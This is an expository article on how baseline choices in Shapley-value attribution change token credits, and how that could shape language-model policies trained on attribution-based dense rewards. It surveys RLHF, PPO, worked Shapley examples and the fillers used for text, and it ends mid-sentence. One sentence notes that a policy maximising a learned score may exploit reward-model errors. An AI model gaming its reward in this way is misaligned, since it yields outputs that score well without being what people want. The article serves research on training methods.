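# How baseline choices in attribution methods could steer policies trained on attribution-derived rewards

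## Background on Shapley credit, baselines and dense rewards

An attribution method assigns each part of a model's input a numerical share of the output. A widely used rule for this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint undertaking among its participants. To credit one part of an input, the rule compares the model's output with that part present and with it absent. Most models can't accept an input with a part missing, so something has to replace it, such as a zero, an average value, a blank or a mask symbol. Researchers call this replacement the baseline, and the credits depend on which one they choose.

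In machine learning, Shapley credits have mostly served as explanations for people to read. Since 2024, several research groups have also used them as rewards for training language models. In that setting, a choice of baseline that would otherwise change only an explanation changes the rewards a model learns from.

### Fine-tuning with a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. RLHF is now one of a larger set of techniques, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers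 a program can check.

The OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes a reward model trained on labelers' rankings of four to nine responses to the same prompt. The model gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. Because the loss depends only on these differences, adding 5 to every score would not change it. The zero point is therefore a convention, and the InstructGPT team set it so that the labelers' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

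The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most RLHF work has updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives PPO step by step. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected and lowers that of the others. PPO reuses each batch for several updates. To limit how far these updates change the policy, it removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set proportion away from its old value.

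A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. With x for the prompt, y for a response of T tokens, R for the reward model's score and β for the strength of the penalty, the reward at token t is

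$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{if } t < T.\end{cases}$$

Each token receives its own share of the penalty, but the score for the whole response's quality is assigned only to the last token. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) calls this a coarse and sparse signal. An answer with nine sound sentences and one false one may get the same score as an answer that is mediocre throughout. The problem gets harder as responses get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, reports that a response runs to about 500 tokens on easy mathematics problems and 10,000–30,000 or more on hard competition problems, and that models using tools routinely produce over 100,000 tokens before receiving a single verdict of success or failure.

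### Reward-to-go, the critic and dense reward

Training does get a late reward back to early tokens, if clumsily. It weights the update for each token by the reward-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

The update for token t leaves out rewards from before token t, since the choice of token t cannot have influenced them. Shen and colleagues prove that this omission changes the noise in the update but not its expected direction. Given the text before token t, the past rewards add up to a fixed number C. Their expected contribution to the update is C times the gradient of the summed probabilities of all possible next tokens. Those probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient is zero.

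If we ignore the penalty and the score comes only at the end, G is the same for every token of a response. For example, the opening word and the decisive step of a proof both get the full score as their weight. Training does come to favor the tokens that tend to occur in responses with good scores, but this takes many sampled responses.

To reduce the noise, a second network called a critic estimates the remaining reward from the prompt and the response so far. Subtracting this estimate from the reward-to-go gives the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected at that point. The critic's estimate depends only on text that precedes the token, so the argument about C applies again and the expected update stays the same. PPO implementations usually also replace part of the later reward with the critic's estimates, which reduces the noise further but introduces the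 critic's errors. Those errors can be large. Shen and colleagues note that the critic must be about as big as the policy and becomes unstable under sparse rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative, uses no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides the result by the group's spread and uses that value as the advantage for every token in the response.

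Another remedy is to change the rewards. A dense reward is given at many points in a response instead of once at the end. The reward model could score the response after every token, but *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) points out that unfinished responses are unlike the reward model's training data, so its scores for them can be inaccurate. Alternatively, the reward model can score the finished response, and that score can then be divided among the response's pieces. Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards (SCAR) is a training method that uses Shapley values to divide the score.

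### The Shapley value

Suppose a response has n units, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences, and write N for the full set of them. The coalition value function v(S) is the score when only the units in the set S are present. Adding unit i to S changes the score by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of i to S. This number depends on what is already there: a word can add a lot to an empty sentence and nothing to one that already has a synonym. The Shapley value deals with the dependence by averaging over every order in which one could add the units:

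$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that, in an order drawn at random, exactly the members of S come before i.

The case for this average over any other rests on four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out as follows:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole amount there is to share.
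- Symmetry: two units that make the same difference to every set get the same credit.
- Dummy: a unit that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if one adds two value functions together, the credits add too.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof breaks v down into a weighted sum of simple games, in each of which some group T produces 1 when all its members are present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives players outside T no credit, and symmetry and efficiency together give each member an equal share of the 1. Linearity then fixes the credits for v.

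The theorem assumes v(∅) = 0. This is natural for a business venture, since a company with no members earns nothing, but a reward model's score with no units present need not be zero. Efficiency then takes a more general form, in which the credits sum to v(N) − v(∅), because the marginal contributions along any order of adding units add up to the change from the empty score v(∅) to the full score v(N).

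### Three words and their credits

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds token rewards from attribution scores. It illustrates the calculation with the response "I like apples", using invented scores and replacing each absent word with a mask token.

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
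| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

Three words can be added in six orders. Each row below shows one order and how much the score rises as each word is added.

| Order of adding | I | like | apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, like, apples | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| I, apples, like | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| like, I, apples | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| like, apples, I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
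| apples, I, like | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| apples, like, I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.62 | 1.17 |

Each row sums to 2.1, and so do the averages before rounding. The formula gives the same result by grouping the orders. For "I" it reads

$$\phi_{\text{I}} = \tfrac13(0.3-0) + \tfrac16(0.9-0.5) + \tfrac16(1.3-1.2) + \tfrac13(2.1-1.7) \approx 0.32.$$

(Two intermediate lines in the appendix of Koo and colleagues use scores that do not appear in their table. Their final credits are nevertheless the ones above.)

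"Apples" gets more than half of the total. "I" adds 0.3 on its own, only 0.1 next to "apples", and 0.4 in the other cases, and its credit is an average of these amounts. Three words need only eight scores, but n units need 2ⁿ. That number passes a million at n = 20, about the point where Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation infeasible. Methods for real responses therefore estimate the credits from a sample of the possible sets or orders, or give credit to units larger than tokens.

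### Where the baseline enters

Seven of the eight scores in the example belong to something other than the actual response. A reward model takes text, and "the response without the word *like*" is not yet a text until somebody decides what goes in the gap. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write the decision into the definition of v. For a model f, an input x and a baseline x′,

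$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S}),$$

so that units in S keep their actual values and all others take their values from the baseline. One can also average over many possible stand-ins, a reference distribution, in place of a single one, but that too is a choice. The axioms do not settle it. They pick out one way of dividing up a given v and have no bearing on which v to divide. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which made Shapley credits popular in machine learning under the name SHAP, proves its uniqueness theorem "for a given simplified input mapping", and that mapping is where the filler comes in.

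Sarpong and Commey give an example in which a model multiplies two numbers. The input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), changing either number alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets a credit of ½. Against the baseline (1, 0), the first number already has its input value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. (They work this second case with a related method, Integrated Gradients, but the Shapley formula gives the same answer.) Both splits are correct for the same model and input because credit is measured relative to the baseline.

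The simplest way for a baseline to affect the credits is through the empty score. In the formula for φᵢ, v(∅) occurs exactly once, in the term where S is empty. Its sign there is negative and its weight is

$$\frac{0!\,(n-1)!}{n!} = \frac1n.$$

Raising v(∅) by c and leaving every other score alone therefore lowers each credit by c/n, and the total by c. If the fully masked sentence had scored 0.6 instead of 0, the three credits would each fall by 0.2, to 0.12, 0.42 and 0.97, and would sum to 1.5. The words would keep the same ranking, but "apples" would go from about 3.7 times the credit of "I" to more than 8 times. If the fully masked sentence scored above 0.95, the credit of "I" would turn negative, even though the response and its score of 2.1 had not changed.

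In practice, changing the filler would rarely change only the empty score. It would also change the scores of partly masked sentences, which determine how the total credit set by the empty score is divided among the words. For example, if "apples" among masks scored 1.5 instead of 1.2, its credit would rise by 0.1 and the credits of "I" and "like" would fall by 0.05 each, with the total still at 2.1.

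The reward model's arbitrary zero does not affect the credits, because adding a constant to all eight scores cancels out of every marginal contribution. This holds only if v(∅) is the score that the reward model gives to the baseline text. If an implementation instead sets v(∅) to 0, in keeping with the original theorem, the arbitrary zero does affect the credits, because shifting the other seven scores by k shifts each credit by k/n.

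Reinforcement learning has its own meanings for "baseline" and "value function". There, a baseline is a quantity subtracted from the reward-to-go to reduce noise, and a value function is the expected future reward, which the critic estimates. From here on, both terms have only their attribution meanings, the reinforcement-learning quantity is called the critic, and a rival method in an experiment is called a comparison method. The two kinds of baseline can also affect training differently. Subtracting the critic's estimate leaves the expected update unchanged, because the estimate is fixed before the policy chooses the token. An attribution baseline is part of the reward calculation itself, through credits that depend on the whole response, including later tokens, so the same guarantee does not automatically apply.

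In the example, a single reward at the end gives all three words a reward-to-go of 2.1. Giving the credits word by word instead makes the reward-to-go 2.1 at "I", 1.78 at "like" and 1.17 at "apples". With the empty score at 0.6, these values become 1.5, 1.38 and 0.97. The policy wrote the same sentence in each case, and the reward model gave it the same score. This raises the question of how the choice of baseline affects what a policy learns when these credits are its reward.

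## One prediction model with several Shapley explanations

The choice of baseline can affect training only if it changes the credits noticeably. Most of the evidence that it does comes from prediction models that take a row of a table as input, such as a loan application or a patient's record. Each entry in the row is a feature that receives credit. Nobody in these studies trained a policy on the credits. In most of them, the researchers kept the model and input fixed, changed what stood in for the absent features, and compared the results.

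### A feature and its copy

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The model takes two features and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, both features are 0 in half the rows and both are 1 in the other half. The input is (1, 1), so the output is 1.

The scores v(S) can come from a fixed baseline, as in the masked sentence, or from an average over a reference distribution, here the rows X of the data. There are two ways to take that average:

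$$\begin{aligned}
\text{independent replacement:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;\, X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]\\
\text{conditional replacement:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Independent replacement draws the absent features from all the rows, whatever the present features are. Conditional replacement draws them only from rows that match the present features. (Independent replacement also goes by the names marginal, interventional and off-manifold, and conditional replacement by observational and on-manifold.)

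| What stands in for an absent feature | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional replacement | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Independent and conditional replacement differ only in v({2}), the average output when we know only that the second feature is 1. Under independent replacement, the first feature could still be 0 or 1, and the average output is 0.5. Under conditional replacement, the first feature must also be 1, because it is 1 in every row where the second feature is 1, so the average output is 1. Conditional replacement therefore gives the second feature a Shapley value of ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25, although the model never uses it.

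The fixed baselines also change the total attribution. The baseline (1, 1) equals the input, so the total is zero, and x₁ gets zero even though the model depends entirely on it.

The average of the two fixed-baseline results is (0.5, 0), the same as under independent replacement. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) shows that, in general, averaging the credits over many fixed baselines gives the same answer as averaging the scores before computing the credits. A reference distribution is therefore a weighted set of baselines.

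Even "independent" sampling can be done in two ways. One can draw all the absent features from the same row, which preserves the relations among them, or draw each from a separate row. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with the product x₁x₂ on the same data. The average product is 0.5 when the two features are drawn together and 0.25 when they are drawn separately. The credits for the input (1, 1) sum to its output, 1, minus this average, so they total 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

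### What each method guarantees

Shapley's axioms hold for v in every row of the table. But a user usually cares about the model f, and v can depend on a feature that f ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restated the axioms as properties of f and checked several methods against them. They also added an axiom, demand monotonicity: if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it should not lower its credit either.

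| Method | What stands in for absent features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectations | Training rows that match the present features | Can fail dummy, linearity, symmetry and demand monotonicity |
| Baseline Shapley | One chosen input | Satisfies all four |
| Random Baseline Shapley | Inputs drawn from a distribution | Satisfies dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity; satisfies symmetry if the distribution treats the two features alike |
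| Integrated Gradients | One chosen input, approached in a straight line | Satisfies dummy, linearity and symmetry, with a proportionality axiom in place of demand monotonicity |

The failure of demand monotonicity is the most awkward one for anyone who wants to use credits as rewards. For f = 100x + y and data in which (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common, conditional replacement gives y a credit of about 16.1 for the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 for (1, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 increases the output from 100 to 101 but turns y's credit negative. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 in this data, so y = 0 gets credit for the large term that x contributes. A reward equal to y's credit would therefore favour (1, 0), the input with the lower output.

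The linearity failure occurs when one explains each part of a model as a model of its own single feature. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, y gets a credit of 22.5 for the function y² alone and none for x alone. For y² + x, it gets 13.25 instead of the 22.5 that linearity requires. This matters for models built by adding up smaller ones, such as forests of decision trees.

Two attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), Baseline Shapley divides the total of 216 into 170 for x₁ and 46 for x₂. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along the line from baseline to input, divides it into 180 and 36.

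Sundararajan and Najmi also tried the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients, each described by ten features. They fitted a linear model that used three of the features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement). Conditional replacement gave nonzero credit to the seven unused features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

Sparse data caused a further problem. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, fixing any one feature leaves only that patient as a match. Whichever feature comes first in the order gets the whole difference from the average, so all ten features end up with equal credits. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as matches avoids the problem, but the credits then depend on how close a value must be to count as a match, and the two researchers found no clear way to choose that threshold.

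### How far the credits move

Herren and colleagues isolate the effect of the reference distribution. Their simplest model is −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1).

| Reference | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features with mean 0 | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlated features with mean 0, conditional replacement | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Independent features centred on the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
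| Single baseline at 0 | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

For a linear model with independent features, a feature's credit is its coefficient times its distance from the reference mean. The credits therefore equal the coefficients when the mean is 0, and they are all zero when the reference is centred on the input. In the correlated case, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, so learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to 0.9. Because x₁ has a negative coefficient, the score with only x₂ present falls to 0.075, from 1.5 under independence. The credit of x₂ disappears almost completely, and x₃ goes from the smallest credit to the largest. Herren and colleagues call each of these references plausible in some circumstances and point out that the reference is part of the quantity being estimated. More computation gives a more precise answer for one reference but cannot show which reference to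 use.

The choice of output also matters. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) explained the same prediction from two-feature models of a yes-or-no outcome in three forms: log odds, probability and final decision. A higher log odds always means a higher probability, so the first two forms rank all inputs identically. The features were independent, so the dispute over correlated features can't explain the disagreements. Across a million simulated points, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 for the two features' contributions, the disagreements were as follows.

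| Average log odds | Forms compared | Different sign | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Log odds and probability | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| 0 | Probability and decision | 17.51% | 3.42% |
| 0 | Log odds and decision | 21.63% | 6.95% |
| 1 | Log odds and probability | 10.71% | 5.53% |
| 1 | Probability and decision | 16.81% | 5.24% |
| 1 | Log odds and decision | 23.94% | 10.77% |

Suppose a model leans towards yes on average and both features of an input are at their means. On the log-odds scale, both credits are zero, because learning that a feature is average doesn't change the average log odds. On the probability scale, both are positive, because uncertainty about a feature pulls the average probability towards one half, and learning the feature removes some of that uncertainty. When the features vary very little, the probability curve is nearly straight over the relevant range,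 so the disagreement between the two scales almost disappears.

The same choice of scale applies to reward models. Their score differences represent log odds, so a trainer who squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1 before computing attributions could get different credits for the same response, even though the ranking of whole responses stayed the same.

Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, changed only the reference group. They explained their model's estimate of the market value of a football goalkeeper whose reflexes rate 82. Reflexes got the largest positive attribution when the reference group was all players. The attribution was smaller against other goalkeepers and negative against the most valuable goalkeepers. In a second example, a credit-scoring model gave one applicant a prediction close to the median. Monthly income was the most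 important feature against all customers and against those who had repaid, but not against those who had defaulted. The attribution for the applicant's use of revolving credit changed sign in the comparison with defaulters.

These changes of reference are large, but Woźnica and colleagues show that a small one can also change an explanation. They studied partial dependence plots, not Shapley values. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction over a dataset changes as one feature varies. They altered a heart-disease dataset so that each feature's distribution stayed nearly the same and the model's predictions moved by 0.07 on average. The plot rose or fell steadily with the feature on the original data but showed no trend on the altered data. Someone who chooses the reference data can therefore hide a model's reliance on a feature.

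### Should the replacement respect correlations?

Lundberg and Lee's original account of SHAP defined v with conditional replacement, but used independent replacement as an approximation because the conditional averages are hard to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent replacement was the correct way to define v, and that these efforts moved away from it.

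Their argument is causal. The inputs of a program are things one can set by hand. If a clerk types a different income into a loan form, the age field does not change, however closely age and income go together in the population. To find the effect of setting some inputs, one should therefore leave the others with their usual distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S;\, X_{N\setminus S})].$$

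The operator *do*, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, marks a value that somebody sets rather than observes. The right-hand side is independent replacement. The argument doesn't depend on any theory of how age affects income in the world, because its only causal claim is that the program's inputs cause its output. It also explains why giving the copied feature 0.25 is wrong, because changing x₂ alone never changes the output.

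Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the best case for conditional replacement. Independent replacement combines values from different rows, which produces inputs that never occur. The model wasn't trained on these inputs, so its output on them may mean little. In the two-feature example, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same output on every row that can occur, but independent replacement assigns their features (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) respectively. This difference comes entirely from impossible inputs such as (1, 0). Conditional replacement assigns 0.25 to each feature for both models.

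Frye and colleagues showed that this can matter in practice. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further, penalizing its dependence on sex. The altered network agreed with the original on 98.5% of the data. For the altered network, independent replacement gave sex no credit on average, while conditional replacement gave similar credits for both networks. If the first network treated men and women differently, the second did too, and an auditor using independent replacement would have missed it.

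A second experiment used synthetic data for which the right answer was known. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the five largest credits to those five features. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because splicing ordinary rows together created new outliers that the model responded to. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

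However, this experiment is close to a best case for conditional replacement, because Frye and colleagues generated the data and could sample the conditional distributions directly. For most real data, researchers have to estimate these distributions, with another model or with rules about which rows count as similar. The diabetes records show how badly a crude estimate can do.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let each applicant set up to ten features to the average, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. Following the ranking from independent replacement lowered the predicted risk much more. This result follows almost by definition, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly that feature's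 credit under independent replacement. But it does show that someone who wants to change the model's output needs that kind of credit.

In their other test, they wanted to learn about the world. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40 because it shared credit with genes the model had dropped. Part of the advantage came from the model, though. Independent replacement also did better when they used a fitting method that spreads weight over correlated genes.

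Chen and colleagues found that, in a mortality model that does not use body mass index, adding the index to the list of features to explain gave it some conditional credit and reduced the credit of the others. The same happens in the copied-feature example, where x₁ has a credit of 0.5 when it is the only feature listed and 0.25 when x₂ is listed too. Conditional credits therefore depend on which features one chooses to list, as well as on the model.

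According to Chen and colleagues, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, treats the existence of two approaches as an irreconcilable problem for using Shapley values as such measures. Later work has not settled the matter. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the approaches a source of controversy, and Herren and colleagues, in a revision dated August 2026, say the influence of the reference leaves no hope of establishing which Shapley values to use.

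*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result about models that predict equally well. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across the models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. For example, a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the model f = x₁ and x₂ first for the model g = x₂, so it cannot be stable. The theorem concerns the choice among models, so it would hold even if everyone agreed on a baseline.

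### Different baselines for different questions

The goalkeeper's reflexes help explain why his value is higher than a typical player's, and also why it is lower than that of the best goalkeepers. Neither explanation is wrong. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) gives a medical example, in which a model predicts whether a 74-year-old man will die within fifteen years. His age and sex account for much of the prediction when he is compared with the general population, but when he is compared with other older men, sex contributes nothing, age contributes less and his physical activity contributes much more, since few of his peers are as active.

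They also show that some baselines are poorly suited to the question being asked. Image recognition often uses an all-black image as the baseline. A pixel that is already black then matches the baseline and gets almost no credit, even if the dark shape is what makes the object recognisable. Averaging over 1,000 training images instead gave the dark pixels a large share of the credit.

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, turns the idea into a rule for choosing a reference distribution. He regards each one as right for some question. Independent replacement suits an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, and conditional replacement suits someone who wants to exclude impossible inputs. A third option, which follows the causal effects of one feature on another, suits someone planning actions. Watson calls this third option interventional, a name that Chen and Janizek's paper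 uses for independent replacement. Under his rule, the user chooses the reference whose credits lead to the decision with the highest expected benefit, given what the user wants and believes.

Watson illustrates this with two imaginary diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, who have identical records. Bert would rather give up fat than carbohydrates, and Ernie prefers the opposite. The reference chosen for Bert gives body mass index a credit of 94.9 and blood pressure 29.2, which points to a low-fat diet. The reference chosen for Ernie gives them credits of 42.6 and 66.9, which points to a low-carbohydrate diet.

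This is a good reply to the objection that Shapley explanations contradict each other, but it helps less when the credits are rewards. A reader can consider two explanations together, but a training run gives each unit a single number, so somebody has to choose one question in advance, whether or not they realise it. Watson's rule also requires a user with stated preferences, because it selects the reference that serves them. For a reward, the corresponding test would be whether the trained policy turns out better, and one can't tell that from the credits.

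### What a credit cannot show

It is tempting to read a positive credit as a sign that more of the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than guessing. Suppose a user sees only the credits and wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity the chance of keeping the first when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

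$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the model and flips a coin already achieves equality.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The credits satisfy efficiency, and if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function. Shapley values with independent replacement and Integrated Gradients both qualify.
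- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline puts some probability outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, and linear models do not.

The case of a single feature illustrates the proof idea. The credit is f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline distribution. Suppose x is 0.1, the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, and we care about the model between −0.1 and 0.3. We can keep f fixed in that interval and change it elsewhere until the average, and therefore the credit, takes any value we like. So a function that rises in the interval can receive the same credit as one that falls there.

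This is a worst-case result and may not describe a real model, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to take it seriously. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they proved that under mild conditions on the baseline the sign of the credit disagrees with the local slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the credits showed in which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both tests. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its gradient, could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images. They suggest querying the model directly, many times, about the specific change being considered.

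The theorem assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete ones with more than a few possible values. A word in a response is either there or not, so a small change to it is less clearly defined. But a word's credit also depends on how the model scores inputs unlike the one being explained, and in text the filler determines what those inputs are.

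## What stands in for a missing word

In a table, the average income can stand in for a missing one. Words have no average, so anyone who computes credits for text has to choose a filler. Researchers faced the same choice earlier with images. Besides using a black image as the baseline, they tried blurring, which removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes, as Qin, Wang and colleagues note in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), citing Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee's *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020).

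Suppose a passenger asks about a train and the response is "The train does not stop here." The table compares the fillers for the word "not".

| Filler | What the scoring model receives | What "absent" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The train does stop here." | The writer left the word out |
| Blocked attention | All six words, with "not" hidden from the others | A word is there, but the model can't use it |
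| Blank | The other words, with a space or underscores for "not" | There is a visible gap |
| Padding or zero embedding | The other words, with a vector that stands for no word | Whatever the model computes from that vector |
| Mask token | The other words, with the mask token for "not" | The word is unknown, if training gave the token that meaning |
| Sampled text | "The train does usually stop here", "The train does not stop here" and so on | Some likely word is there |

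### Deleting or hiding a word

The main advantage of deletion is that it often gives the model ordinary text. Deleting "not" from "The train does not stop here" leaves a fluent sentence that makes the opposite claim, so the credit for "not" is the difference in score between a right and a wrong answer. Deleting "does" leaves "The train not stop here", which is still clear, but the score may fall because the grammar is broken. The credits therefore mix a word's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the grammar.

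Deleting a word also shortens the response, which could by itself lower the reward score. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Singhal and colleagues that found a strong correlation between reward scores and length.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) keep the text at its original length and block attention to the removed tokens in every layer. Attention is the mechanism language models use to combine information from different positions. Later words keep their places but can't draw on the hidden ones. The researchers count a passage as influential if removing it would change the output substantially, and they test their attributions by how well these predict the effect of removal. This test matches their definition, but it can't show whether hiding a passage is a good substitute for leaving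 it out from the start.

### Blanks, padding and zeros

SCAR replaces absent units with blanks, which are ordinary characters. A language model will have been trained on forms and worksheets that contain blanks, so it may treat the response as an unfinished exercise.

Programs process texts in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones to make the lengths equal. They normally tell the model to ignore those positions, so it generally doesn't learn what a padding token means. If a padding token replaces a word and attention is left on, the model has to process the token as if it were a word. A zero embedding replaces the numbers that represent a word with zeros, which normally don't correspond to any token.

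In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) measured how much such preparation can distort a comparison. They studied classifiers that answer multiple-choice questions and report a "width" between 0 and 1, the amount of probability left undecided between one answer and its alternatives. In each of four pairs of synthetic medical questions, one prompt included a test result and the other didn't. Their attribution method needs prompts of equal length, so they lined up the shared text and padded the unmatched positions. They then compared the test result's effect on the width with and without this preparation.

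| Pair | Effect against the normal prompt | Effect against the padded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.479 | +0.003 |
| 2 | −0.538 | −0.165 |
| 3 | −0.630 | −0.427 |
| 4 | −0.619 | −0.083 |

In the first pair, a large decrease becomes a tiny increase. The Integrated Gradients credits for that pair also sum to +0.003, so they satisfy efficiency for the difference from the padded prompt, but not for the difference that the test result made. Checking that credits add up therefore doesn't detect this problem. These are only four cases, and some of the shift may come from the alignment itself, which could drop or repeat tokens.

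On the same four cases, Achara and colleagues also tried a zero-embedding baseline with a sampling method. The sum of the credits missed its target by a median of 0.64, compared with 0.014 for the padded prompts and 0.065 for ordinary prompts from the training data. Yet the order of the tokens hardly changed when they drew more samples (rank correlation 0.98), so someone who looked only at the ranking would have thought the credits were accurate.

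### When a mask token means "no information"

Some models do learn a meaning for a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, a diffusion language model called Steerling-8B. In standard training for this kind of model, a program picks a masking rate between 0 and 1, replaces each token with the mask token with that probability, and trains the model to predict the originals. The mask token is the same whatever word it replaces, so the model has to rely on the remaining words and learns to treat the token as "no information at this position".

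This training also suits the Shapley formula. If the program draws the rate t uniformly, the chance that exactly the units in S stay visible, among the n − 1 units other than i, is

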